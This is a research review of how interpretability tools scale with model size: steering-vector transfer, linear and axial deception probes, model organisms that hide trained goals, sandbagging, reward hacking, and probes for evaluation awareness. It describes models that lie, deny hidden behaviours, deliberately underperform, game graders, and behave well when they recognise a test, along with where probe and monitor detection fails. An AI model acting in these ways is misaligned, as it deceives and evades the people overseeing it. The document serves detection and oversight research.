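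Vitenko used an unusual method to find the direction, editing text descriptions of activations and converting them back into vectors, so the larger models had no direct equivalent to compare it with. A difference-of-means direction allows a fairer comparison. In the 8B model, the one carried over from the 1.7B model cut token use by 22.0%, and the one built in the 8B model cut it by 26.7%. Vitenko didn't run this comparison on the 235B model. The side effects of Vitenko's direction also carried over. It lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size.

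Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a safety behaviour, and they fitted their maps only on benign inputs. Their direction tracks whether a model will make a harmful tool call, for example to filter out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. The table shows how much steering towards such calls raised their rate in the larger model, in percentage points:

| Models | Carried direction | Larger model's own direction |
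|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Bonás and colleagues chose the steering strength for each direction separately. In the 70B Llama, they applied the model's own direction at twice the strength of the carried one, so the columns are hard to compare, but the carried direction's effect clearly varies a lot between families. Steering the other way reduced harmful calls in the 70B model by 35 points according to the main AI judge, though different judges' estimates ranged from 12 to 39 points.

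A bigger problem is that a control direction computed from shuffled labels raised the rate of harmful calls in the 70B Llama by 46.5 points, more than the carried direction did. Shuffling the labels removes the information about which inputs led to harmful calls, but the result is still a combination of real activations, so it probably lies along directions that the model uses. Random directions changed the rate in the larger models by at most 1.6 points. That would normally be strong evidence that the carried direction is specific, but random vectors mostly don't lie along directions the model uses, so they are too weak a control.

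A direction carried from one model to another sometimes works no better than a random vector. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. The models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. In six of twelve pairings, a direction carried from another model removed the code from 13 to 46 of 115 answers, depending on the pairing, but random or orthogonal vectors of the same length did about as well. When Syed steered a model with its own direction, these controls generally had much less effect than the real direction. Syed suggests that the carried vectors work because the target model is sensitive to being disturbed. The maps used to carry directions between models may also be poor, since Syed used only 115 prompts for the whole procedure and the activations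 have thousands of dimensions.

### Probes and steering vectors

Probes seem to transfer more reliably than steering vectors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used maps fitted on neutral text to transfer directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the margin by which the target model's own probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

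Part of that gap comes from the metric, because the target's own probes have AUROCs close to 1, where AUROC hardly distinguishes a good probe from a better one. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65–79% and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also predicted activations less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral text, so errors in the maps may explain some of the steering loss.

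Since these models come from different families, transfer doesn't strictly require shared training data or a shared tokenizer. Equal size isn't sufficient for transfer either. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) took directions for behaviours such as self-correction from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and added them to an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model. Increasing the strength of the added directions had no consistent effect on the chat model's behaviour. This supports the concern that differences in post-training can matter more than size.

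### What a map can't supply

Fitting a map requires the large model's activations, so outside researchers can't use a map to study a closed model. Bonás and colleagues also needed the larger model's responses to choose a layer and a steering strength. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone with that access can look for the direction in the large model directly. A company might still benefit if labels are expensive, because it could label examples once, train a probe on a small model, and use unlabelled text to transfer that probe to each new large model.

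A map also can't carry over a concept that the small model lacks. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so a linear map from the smaller model can't reach at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger one's space. Chen and colleagues found that SAE features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently between two sizes of GPT-2, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that a larger model may use most of its extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. A crosscoder doesn't avoid the problem, because the method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) rebuilds a steering vector using only the features that both models share.

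Circuits, the sets of components that together perform a task, may be harder to transfer than single directions. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) found that circuit transfer worked less well as the difference in model size grew. Mapping from a large model to a small one was often easier than the reverse.

Bello and colleagues originally tested models that differed 4.5-fold in parameter count, which left open whether a very small model could steer a 70-billion-parameter one. Vitenko's largest transfer was to a model with 138 times as many parameters, or about 13 times as many if one counts only the 22 billion that the largest Qwen3 uses on each token. But the small models already refuse requests and double-check sums, and none of these experiments transferred a direction for deliberate lying, or for recognising a test, into a model with 70 billion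 parameters or more.

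## Probes for lying and cheating across model sizes

Most lie-detection researchers train a new probe on each model instead of translating one from a smaller model. The evidence about the effect of model size therefore comes from applying the same method to many models and comparing the results.

### From false statements to lies

Early truth probes used a direction in a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues found such a direction without labelled examples in 2023, and Marks and Tegmark found one using labels. As Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that a two-dimensional subspace separates true from false across topics, types of statement and model families. A two-dimensional subspace can include a direction that flips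 with the wording, as the most prominent direction did for Marks and Tegmark's number statements in LLaMA-2-13B.

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 study of the chat version of that model, compared many ways of building a probe and tested each on new datasets. Thirty-six percent of the methods reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset, and the best reached 92%.

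Researchers supplied all these statements, but a lie detector has to work on the model's own replies. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, questions an assumption behind such detectors, that deception requires a false statement. A model can also mislead people with true statements, which a truth probe wouldn't be expected to flag.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) collected activations from Llama 3.3 70B on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement and trained a linear probe on the last five remaining tokens. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's output over all the reply's tokens. They then tested the probe on deceptive behaviour in more realistic cases, such as a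 simulated trader hiding insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a test (*sandbagging*). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%, but this figure depended on a mistake in setting the threshold. To flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the replies' average token scores. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead takes the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the replies, which made the threshold too low. With the correct threshold, detection on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs.

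Apollo Research noted failures it could not easily explain, including an honest reply that the probe flagged as deceptive. It also wanted tests in which the transcript doesn't give the deception away. In the insider-trading case, for example, a reader of the whole conversation can tell that the trader is lying, and the same information is available to the probe.

### Size sweeps on prompted lies

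*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) tested linear probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in parameters. The correlation between model size and probe accuracy was 0.81, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy between models.

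They also found that the best layer for a probe varies between models and tasks, and that the deception direction rotates gradually from one layer to the next. Combining probes from several layers improved AUROC by 29%, to 0.95, on an insider-trading test and by 78%, to 0.91, on a harmful-knowledge test, where models give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. If those gains are relative, single-layer probes scored about 0.74 and 0.51, and the second score is no better than guessing. If a comparison across model sizes uses the same layer in every model, a poor choice of layer could therefore look like an effect of size.

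Cooney and colleagues ran a wider study, covering 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They gave each model trivia questions and kept only the ones it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question twice, once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that lead the model to lie through pressure, role-play or direct orders. Half of the lying prompts also included an instruction to stick to the lie if challenged.

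The comparison covers four detectors. The first is a probe built with the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, the "did you lie?" probe, asks the model that question after it answers and reads the activations where the model says yes or no. The third uses no activations. It asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's chain of thought and answer.

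All four methods did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the Artificial Analysis capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Part of the judge's trend probably reflects whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 2 and 3 models, which answer directly, and at least 0.74 on all the others.

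The trend with size is less clear within model families. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two probes in three families from the sweep, with models ordered by total parameter count. A label such as 30B-A3B means the model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion on each token.

| Models | Goldowsky-Dill recipe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3: 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 |
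| Qwen3.5: 4B, 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
| Gemma 4: E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |

In Gemma 4, one probe improves with each increase in model size, while the other does worst on the largest model. In both Qwen families, neither probe does best on the largest model. Using a newer model seems to help more than using a larger one. The probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe scored 0.89 on both Qwen3.5 4B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, but 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the drops in score may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a weaker signal.

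The "did you lie?" probe also requires a model that can answer questions about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained it to have. It falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of its answers about each behaviour. Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

### A sweep that measures something else

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how including a lie detector in training affects a model. In *preference learning*, developers train a model to give the replies that raters prefer, so the model can learn to lie if raters believe its lies. The team trained a linear probe at the middle layer of each model to flag suspicious replies for a careful, expensive rater, while a cheap rater judged the rest.

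They simulated both raters. If $R_t$ is the score of a truthful reply and $R_d$ the score of a deceptive one, the chance that the truthful reply wins is

$$P(\text{truthful}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}$$

Truthful replies score 1, lies the probe flags score −1, and lies it misses score 2. The raters therefore prefer a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time, but a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

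When the probe was set to catch 99% of lies in the labelled data, lies it missed made up 34% of the trained model's replies for a Llama with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. At high detection rates, the downward trend remains significant without the 405-billion model, which was used in few experiments. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern, with more noise.

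This is good news for the training method, but weak evidence that lies are easier to detect in larger models. In its summary of the study, FAR.AI credits larger models' richer internal representations with producing stronger detectors, but the probe's AUROC was above 0.98 at every size. Much of the drop in undetected lies occurred because larger models told fewer of them even before the final stage of training, which keeps each model close to its starting behavior. Larger models also learned the raters' preferences better, including the cheap rater's preference for lies when the probe missed many of them, which tended to increase undetected lies.

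### Results that seem to show the opposite

In 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that probes built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model. Cooney and colleagues point out that a result from one model can't establish whether its capability was the reason. Their own sweep makes that explanation less likely, because the same method works on prompted lies in open models that are much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two teams also define lying differently. Rowan Wang's team counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context, while Cooney and colleagues require it to hold that belief in the context where it makes the false statement. Under the looser definition, some of the statements counted as lies may have had no internal sign of lying for a probe to detect.

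Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) report in *Seamless Deception* that larger models conceal knowledge better, but they did not use activations to detect concealment. They told or trained models to hide what they know about a topic, such as athletes or wars, and then had them write short stories about something else. A small language model classified whether the writer of each story was hiding knowledge. It sometimes detected prompted concealment in models with about 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did no better than chance, even after training on stories by the same model it was judging. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, detection performance declined as model size increased.

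The stories are about something else and contain no lies, so this test measures whether an instruction to conceal leaves traces in unrelated text. Larger models may be better at following the instruction only where it applies. Concealment that came from training was easy to spot at every size because the training had made the models less fluent and more repetitive. Both results are compatible with activation probes working better in larger models, and Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to more than a model's text.

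*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested activation probes and at first found that they get worse as models get larger. Kumar trained the probes on the Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using system prompts that asked for honest or deceptive answers. AUROC was at least 0.998 on test data similar to the training data. Kumar then changed the style of the answers, for instance to pirate talk or Shakespearean English. According to a third-party summary of the paper, average AUROC on these answers was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

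The probes performed well again when Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data. On four other, unseen styles, they averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had made model size look harmful. Both models represented the difference between the two kinds of answer, but a probe trained on plain text had learned to rely on something else that also separated its examples. A wider model may contain more such shortcuts, which would explain why the larger model's probe failed more badly.

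Kumar's data also bear on whether larger models split deception into more concepts. A probe restricted to one direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. According to the summary, these results showed no steady trend with model size, and five directions were enough to reach at least 0.90 in every model. Even in small models, deception seems to need several directions rather than a single "lie direction".

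### One probe for different kinds of lie

The post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tests five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three of Apollo Research's datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging). Its author trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on all three. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 across datasets. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

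The gap between these numbers and the 0.96 to 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B doesn't show that small models lack a general representation of deception, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probes on a separate set of instructions to be honest or deceptive, whereas the probes in the post were trained on the test scenarios themselves. The role-play replies are free text and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers, so a probe could learn to recognise the format. Detection within the sandbagging data was near-perfect even for the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests a shortcut.

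The 70-billion-parameter model also generated the text in all these tests, and the small models only read it. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama therefore measured how that model represents a lie written by another model, which it may not have recognised as a lie. Repeating the full set of cross-dataset tests on the 70B model, and also having each small model write its own replies, would show how much of the gap is due to size.

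FAR.AI's results confirm that mismatched data make probes less accurate in larger models too. When FAR.AI trained its Qwen3 probes on a different dataset from the test data and set them to catch 90% of lies, the probes wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful replies. With matching data, the rate was below 3% for every model above 1 billion parameters. The source of the text also mattered. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on text by frontier models and set to catch nearly all lies flagged more than half of the truthful replies that the Llama had written itself.

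*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers an explanation for why deception probes can fail outside their training data. The directions a probe weights most heavily tend to reflect surface features of its training set, while other directions capture the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly and carry over to new data. A language model can help find these more abstract directions by looking at the examples that activate each direction most and least. Restricting the probe to the directions the language model picked closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable choice on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a sandbagging test.

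Researchers disagree about whether to keep looking for a general probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, recommend separate probes for the kinds of deception an organisation is worried about. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of a detector's performance to the instructions used in its training data, and reports an average improvement of 20% from instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. But when Cooney and colleagues trained their probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5 27B, a closely related model of the same size.

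### Lies that come from training

A frontier model that hides a goal it acquired in training won't have a system prompt telling it to lie. To approximate this situation, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms based on Qwen3.5 27B or Qwen3.6 27B. One invents academic citations, another deliberately does badly at maths when the question is in English, and the organisms described earlier tailor their answers to the user's gender. All of them deny their behaviour when asked, although their chains of thought mention it. Cooney and colleagues kept only the denials where the chain of thought showed that the model believed otherwise.

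The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on these lies than on prompted lies from the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Trained | AUROC, prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that reads the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues selected lies that show up in the reasoning, which favours this judge.

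The two tests differ in the kind of lie as well as in training. The prompted lies are wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained ones are denials such as "I don't have any information about your gender". To separate the two factors, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen3.5 27B the gender secret as an instruction. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe fell to a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, and the unrelated-questions detector did about as badly. These two detectors fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained version probably comes from the training.

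A training method can also make deception easier to detect, as it did in Ashok and colleagues' experiment. Whether a model was trained or prompted to deceive is therefore a poor predictor of whether a detector will work. It matters more what the model says, whether it believes otherwise at that point, and what else the training changed. It is also disputed whether any of these model organisms resembles a frontier model with a hidden goal. All 13 are about the same size, so the experiment can't show how trained lying changes with scale.

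### More data, and probes that read several layers

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026 by another team at FAR.AI, reports much better results on organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They mostly used lies that contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a tool call, because the label is then the same for every model. Many transcripts also include a question like "Did you answer accurately?" and a truthful or false reply.

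They compared simple linear probes with larger ones. The largest, called an *axial probe*, is a small transformer. It reads six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, at every token of the last exchange. To score a reply, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the model once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and take the difference between the probe's two scores. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

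To compare their probes with the "did you lie?" probe, they tested both kinds on denials by seven organisms, against honest answers to other questions. For this comparison they left the organisms' reasoning in the conversation and added no follow-up question. They also give AUROCs for linear probes trained on their data at each of four deeper layers:

| Organisms | "Did you lie?" probe | Single-layer linear, new data | Axial probe, new data |
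|---|---|---|---|
| Four with assorted hidden behaviours | about 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Two with a gender secret | about 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Maths sandbagger | about 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median of all seven | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The median rose by 0.19. If we compare the axial probe with the best single layer, about half of that gain comes from the probe's design, and the rest from the training data and other differences, such as the choice of questions. If we compare it with the worst of the four layers, the design accounts for all of it. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to the detectors, because the organisms' activations contained more information about the hidden goals than a single-layer probe trained on lies about cities could extract.

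The new probes still aren't reliable lie detectors. When the reasoning was left out of the conversation, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 over eight organisms, but at a 2% false positive rate it caught a median of only 40% of the lies, and only 5% of the maths sandbagger's. A much simpler method, which asks the organism whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", also had a median AUROC of 0.91. It clearly beat the axial probe on the two gender organisms, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.96 against 0.81 and 0.83.

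The eighth organism helps show that the probe doesn't just recognise the words of a denial. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. It denies having this goal to both groups. The probe separated the false denials to business customers from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, with whom the organism has no such goal. The probe may fail on the maths sandbagger for a similar reason, since that organism's belief may not be active when someone asks about it without earlier context. When the team put an example of its sandbagging earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

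This study also includes size sweeps on five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, three Nemotron-3 models from Nvidia, and Kimi K3. One sweep uses false statements that result from the developers' ordinary training. Models from Chinese companies often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions, but the same model sometimes answers the same question truthfully. In every model except the smallest, all four types of probe distinguished the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is the closest thing to a size sweep on trained lying, although a probe could do well partly by recognising official phrasing, and the study assumes that the models know the facts they contradict.

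In another sweep, the probes monitored models using tools in SHADE-Arena, a test suite in which an agent has both an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. Every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Among the larger models, size made less difference, and the linear probes did nearly as well as the larger probes except on Kimi K3, where the axial probe reached 0.98 and the linear probes 0.89. These results largely fit the argument about interference, under which extra width should help narrow models a lot but add little beyond a few thousand dimensions. The gap on Kimi K3 also suggests that a method that works well enough on mid-sized models can fall behind on the largest ones.

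Probes were also less robust on small models. Changing the follow-up question shifted a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 on the versions with 9 billion parameters or more. The axial probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of honest replies in the training transcripts. On the political questions, this threshold caught 86–100% of false answers in the four larger Qwen3.5 models and flagged at most 4% of honest ones, but in the 2B model it flagged most of the honest answers too. Negative results from a model that small therefore do not reliably predict how the same probe would perform on a larger one.

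The probes also did better than language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On Qwen3.5 397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the strongest such monitor. The difference is larger at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. At a false positive rate of 1% in BashArena, a similar suite for system administration, a probe caught 73% of harmful steps and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%. The team set the thresholds for both on the test data, so both detection rates are probably higher than a company would see in deployment.

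### Cheating on tasks

*Reward hacking* is getting credit for a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by copying a known solution or exploiting a bug in the grader. It doesn't require a false statement, so a lie detector might miss it. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) reports reward hacking in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It occurred in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the test.

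They then computed a difference-of-means direction from simple, artificial code examples with and without cheating, using the method Marks and Tegmark used for truth. To learn what the direction represents, they searched ordinary web text for the passages that activate it most. One passage describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only on speed tests, and another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later in an almost invisible signal. Neither contains code like the training examples, so the direction seems to respond to a general idea of gaming a measure. Bergen and colleagues report that their probes also detect reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data.

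This result shows that a method from 2023 still finds a meaningful direction in some of the largest open models. All three models are large, so the result doesn't show a trend with size. A 7-billion-parameter model may cheat too rarely, or too simply, for a useful comparison.

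## Probes for awareness of being tested across model sizes

A safety test is only informative if the model would behave the same way outside it. A model with *evaluation awareness* recognizes that it is being tested, so it could behave well just for the test. Asking the model is a poor way to check for this because the question itself suggests a test. Researchers have instead looked for evaluation awareness in activations, and their claims about how it grows with model size have changed as they studied more models.

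### A signal in one 70-billion-parameter model

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote pairs of short texts that ask the same question, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and differ only in the answer, yes or no. Their probe is the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

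The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80 on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Random directions at the same layer scored 0.517, and classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special characters stayed below 0.6. The probe also classified most prompts in three of four deception datasets as test-like, including all the insider-trading prompts.

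When Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, steering with the direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the end of the prompt recovered 83%. They suspect that the model doesn't use this representation when it sandbags.

### A scaling law from four families

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same pairs and method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. They gave each model the score of its best layer:

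$$S = \max_{\ell} \left| \mathrm{AUROC}_{\ell} - 0.5 \right|$$

Because of the absolute value, a probe that consistently ranks tests below ordinary prompts scores as well as one that ranks them above.

They report that $S$ follows a power law, $S = aN^{b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in size would multiply the score by $10^{b}$. The September 2025 version of the paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no value for $b$ or measure of fit. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed the team's released scores and reports a correlation of 0.60 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Size therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation between models.

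Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the law can be used to forecast evaluation awareness, and even deceptive behaviour, in larger models, but they give no forecast for any particular size. A power law couldn't hold at every size, because $S$ can't exceed 0.5. A probe that separates two kinds of prompt also doesn't measure deception.

The trend also depends on leaving out Qwen 2.5. Chaudhary and colleagues tested that family, found its scores didn't rise with size, and excluded it from the main analysis, citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. The abstract of their forum post still describes a plan to look for the trend in the Qwen and LLaMA families. Contamination is a reasonable worry, but excluding the family that doesn't fit makes the trend look more general than it is.

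### More sizes from the same families

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same 203 pairs on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The last column of the table shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a SAD prompt was a test, counting only parseable answers.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
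|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
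| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

As model size increases, the score rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen 2.5, but falls in Gemma 2. A 1-billion-parameter Llama has the highest score of any model. Manek concludes that the data don't support a universal power law.

Testing only a few model sizes can easily produce an apparent trend. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six Qwen sizes, the larger model scores higher in 7 and lower in 8. Chaudhary and colleagues had only two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and a single GPT-OSS model.

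Pooling model families can also produce a trend. The correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is about −0.55 across all 11 of Manek's models, but only −0.12 within Qwen. Removing the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma weakens the pooled correlation to −0.20. Chaudhary and colleagues' upward trend has a similar weakness, because its only model with more than 27 billion parameters is Llama 3.1 70B.

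Manek also checked for contamination in two ways. None of the three families was unusually good at completing SAD questions when given the first 60%, and SAD prompts were harder for all 11 models to predict than comparison prompts. Noël points out that the two sets of prompts differ in format, which weakens the second result. Still, neither check gives a reason to exclude Qwen.

### The wording of the contrast

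Any such probe needs someone to write the texts that define "test" and "not a test". Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, put the same tasks after each, and built a direction from all 36 combinations. The table shows $S$ for four Qwen 2.5 models when the test description is always a monitored trial and only the description of ordinary use changes:

| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
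|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes weren't just noise from the choice of SAD prompts, since slopes computed on separate halves of the prompts agreed closely. Both signs also appeared across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, although 67% of the combinations showed a rise in Qwen3 and 83% did in OLMo-2. Any general tendency is probably upwards, but a study that used only one wording could easily miss it.

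Different wordings also produce different directions, so a reported "evaluation awareness direction" is one of many for that model. Two directions built from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. The average cosine between directions from two different combinations was 0.37.

Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek to wording, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both used Nguyen and colleagues' pairs unchanged. They tested different generations of Gemma and Llama, which may matter, and prompt formatting may matter too. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives, and Manek's released code contains two formats with no record of which one produced the published numbers. Noël also found two released score files whose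 rows and columns seem to be swapped, and the sign of one published trend depends on which orientation is correct.

### Taking the best layer

Picking the best layer in each model raises the AUROC even if the probe has learned nothing. On 400 balanced prompts, a direction unrelated to the labels typically has an AUROC about 0.02 away from 0.5. Neighbouring layers are similar, so a model has fewer independent layers than actual ones. Noël estimates that the models in Chaudhary and colleagues' study have between 4 and 44.5 independent layers. The best of 4 independent layers is typically 0.04 away from 0.5, and the best of 44 is 0.07 away.

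As with similarity scores, deeper models get more chances at a high score, which could create a scaling trend where none exists, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. Correcting for this removes about 30% of the typical model's score, but it removes nearly as much from small models as from large ones, and the correlation between score and size only falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

The position of the best layer is less reliable than its score. Manek found that the best layer is near the end of small Qwen and Gemma models but much earlier in large ones. But if AUROC is almost the same at many layers, a handful of prompts can determine which layer scores highest. When Noël resampled the SAD prompts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in the worst case across 83%. The best layer's depth may really change with model size, but this measure is too unstable to establish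 that.

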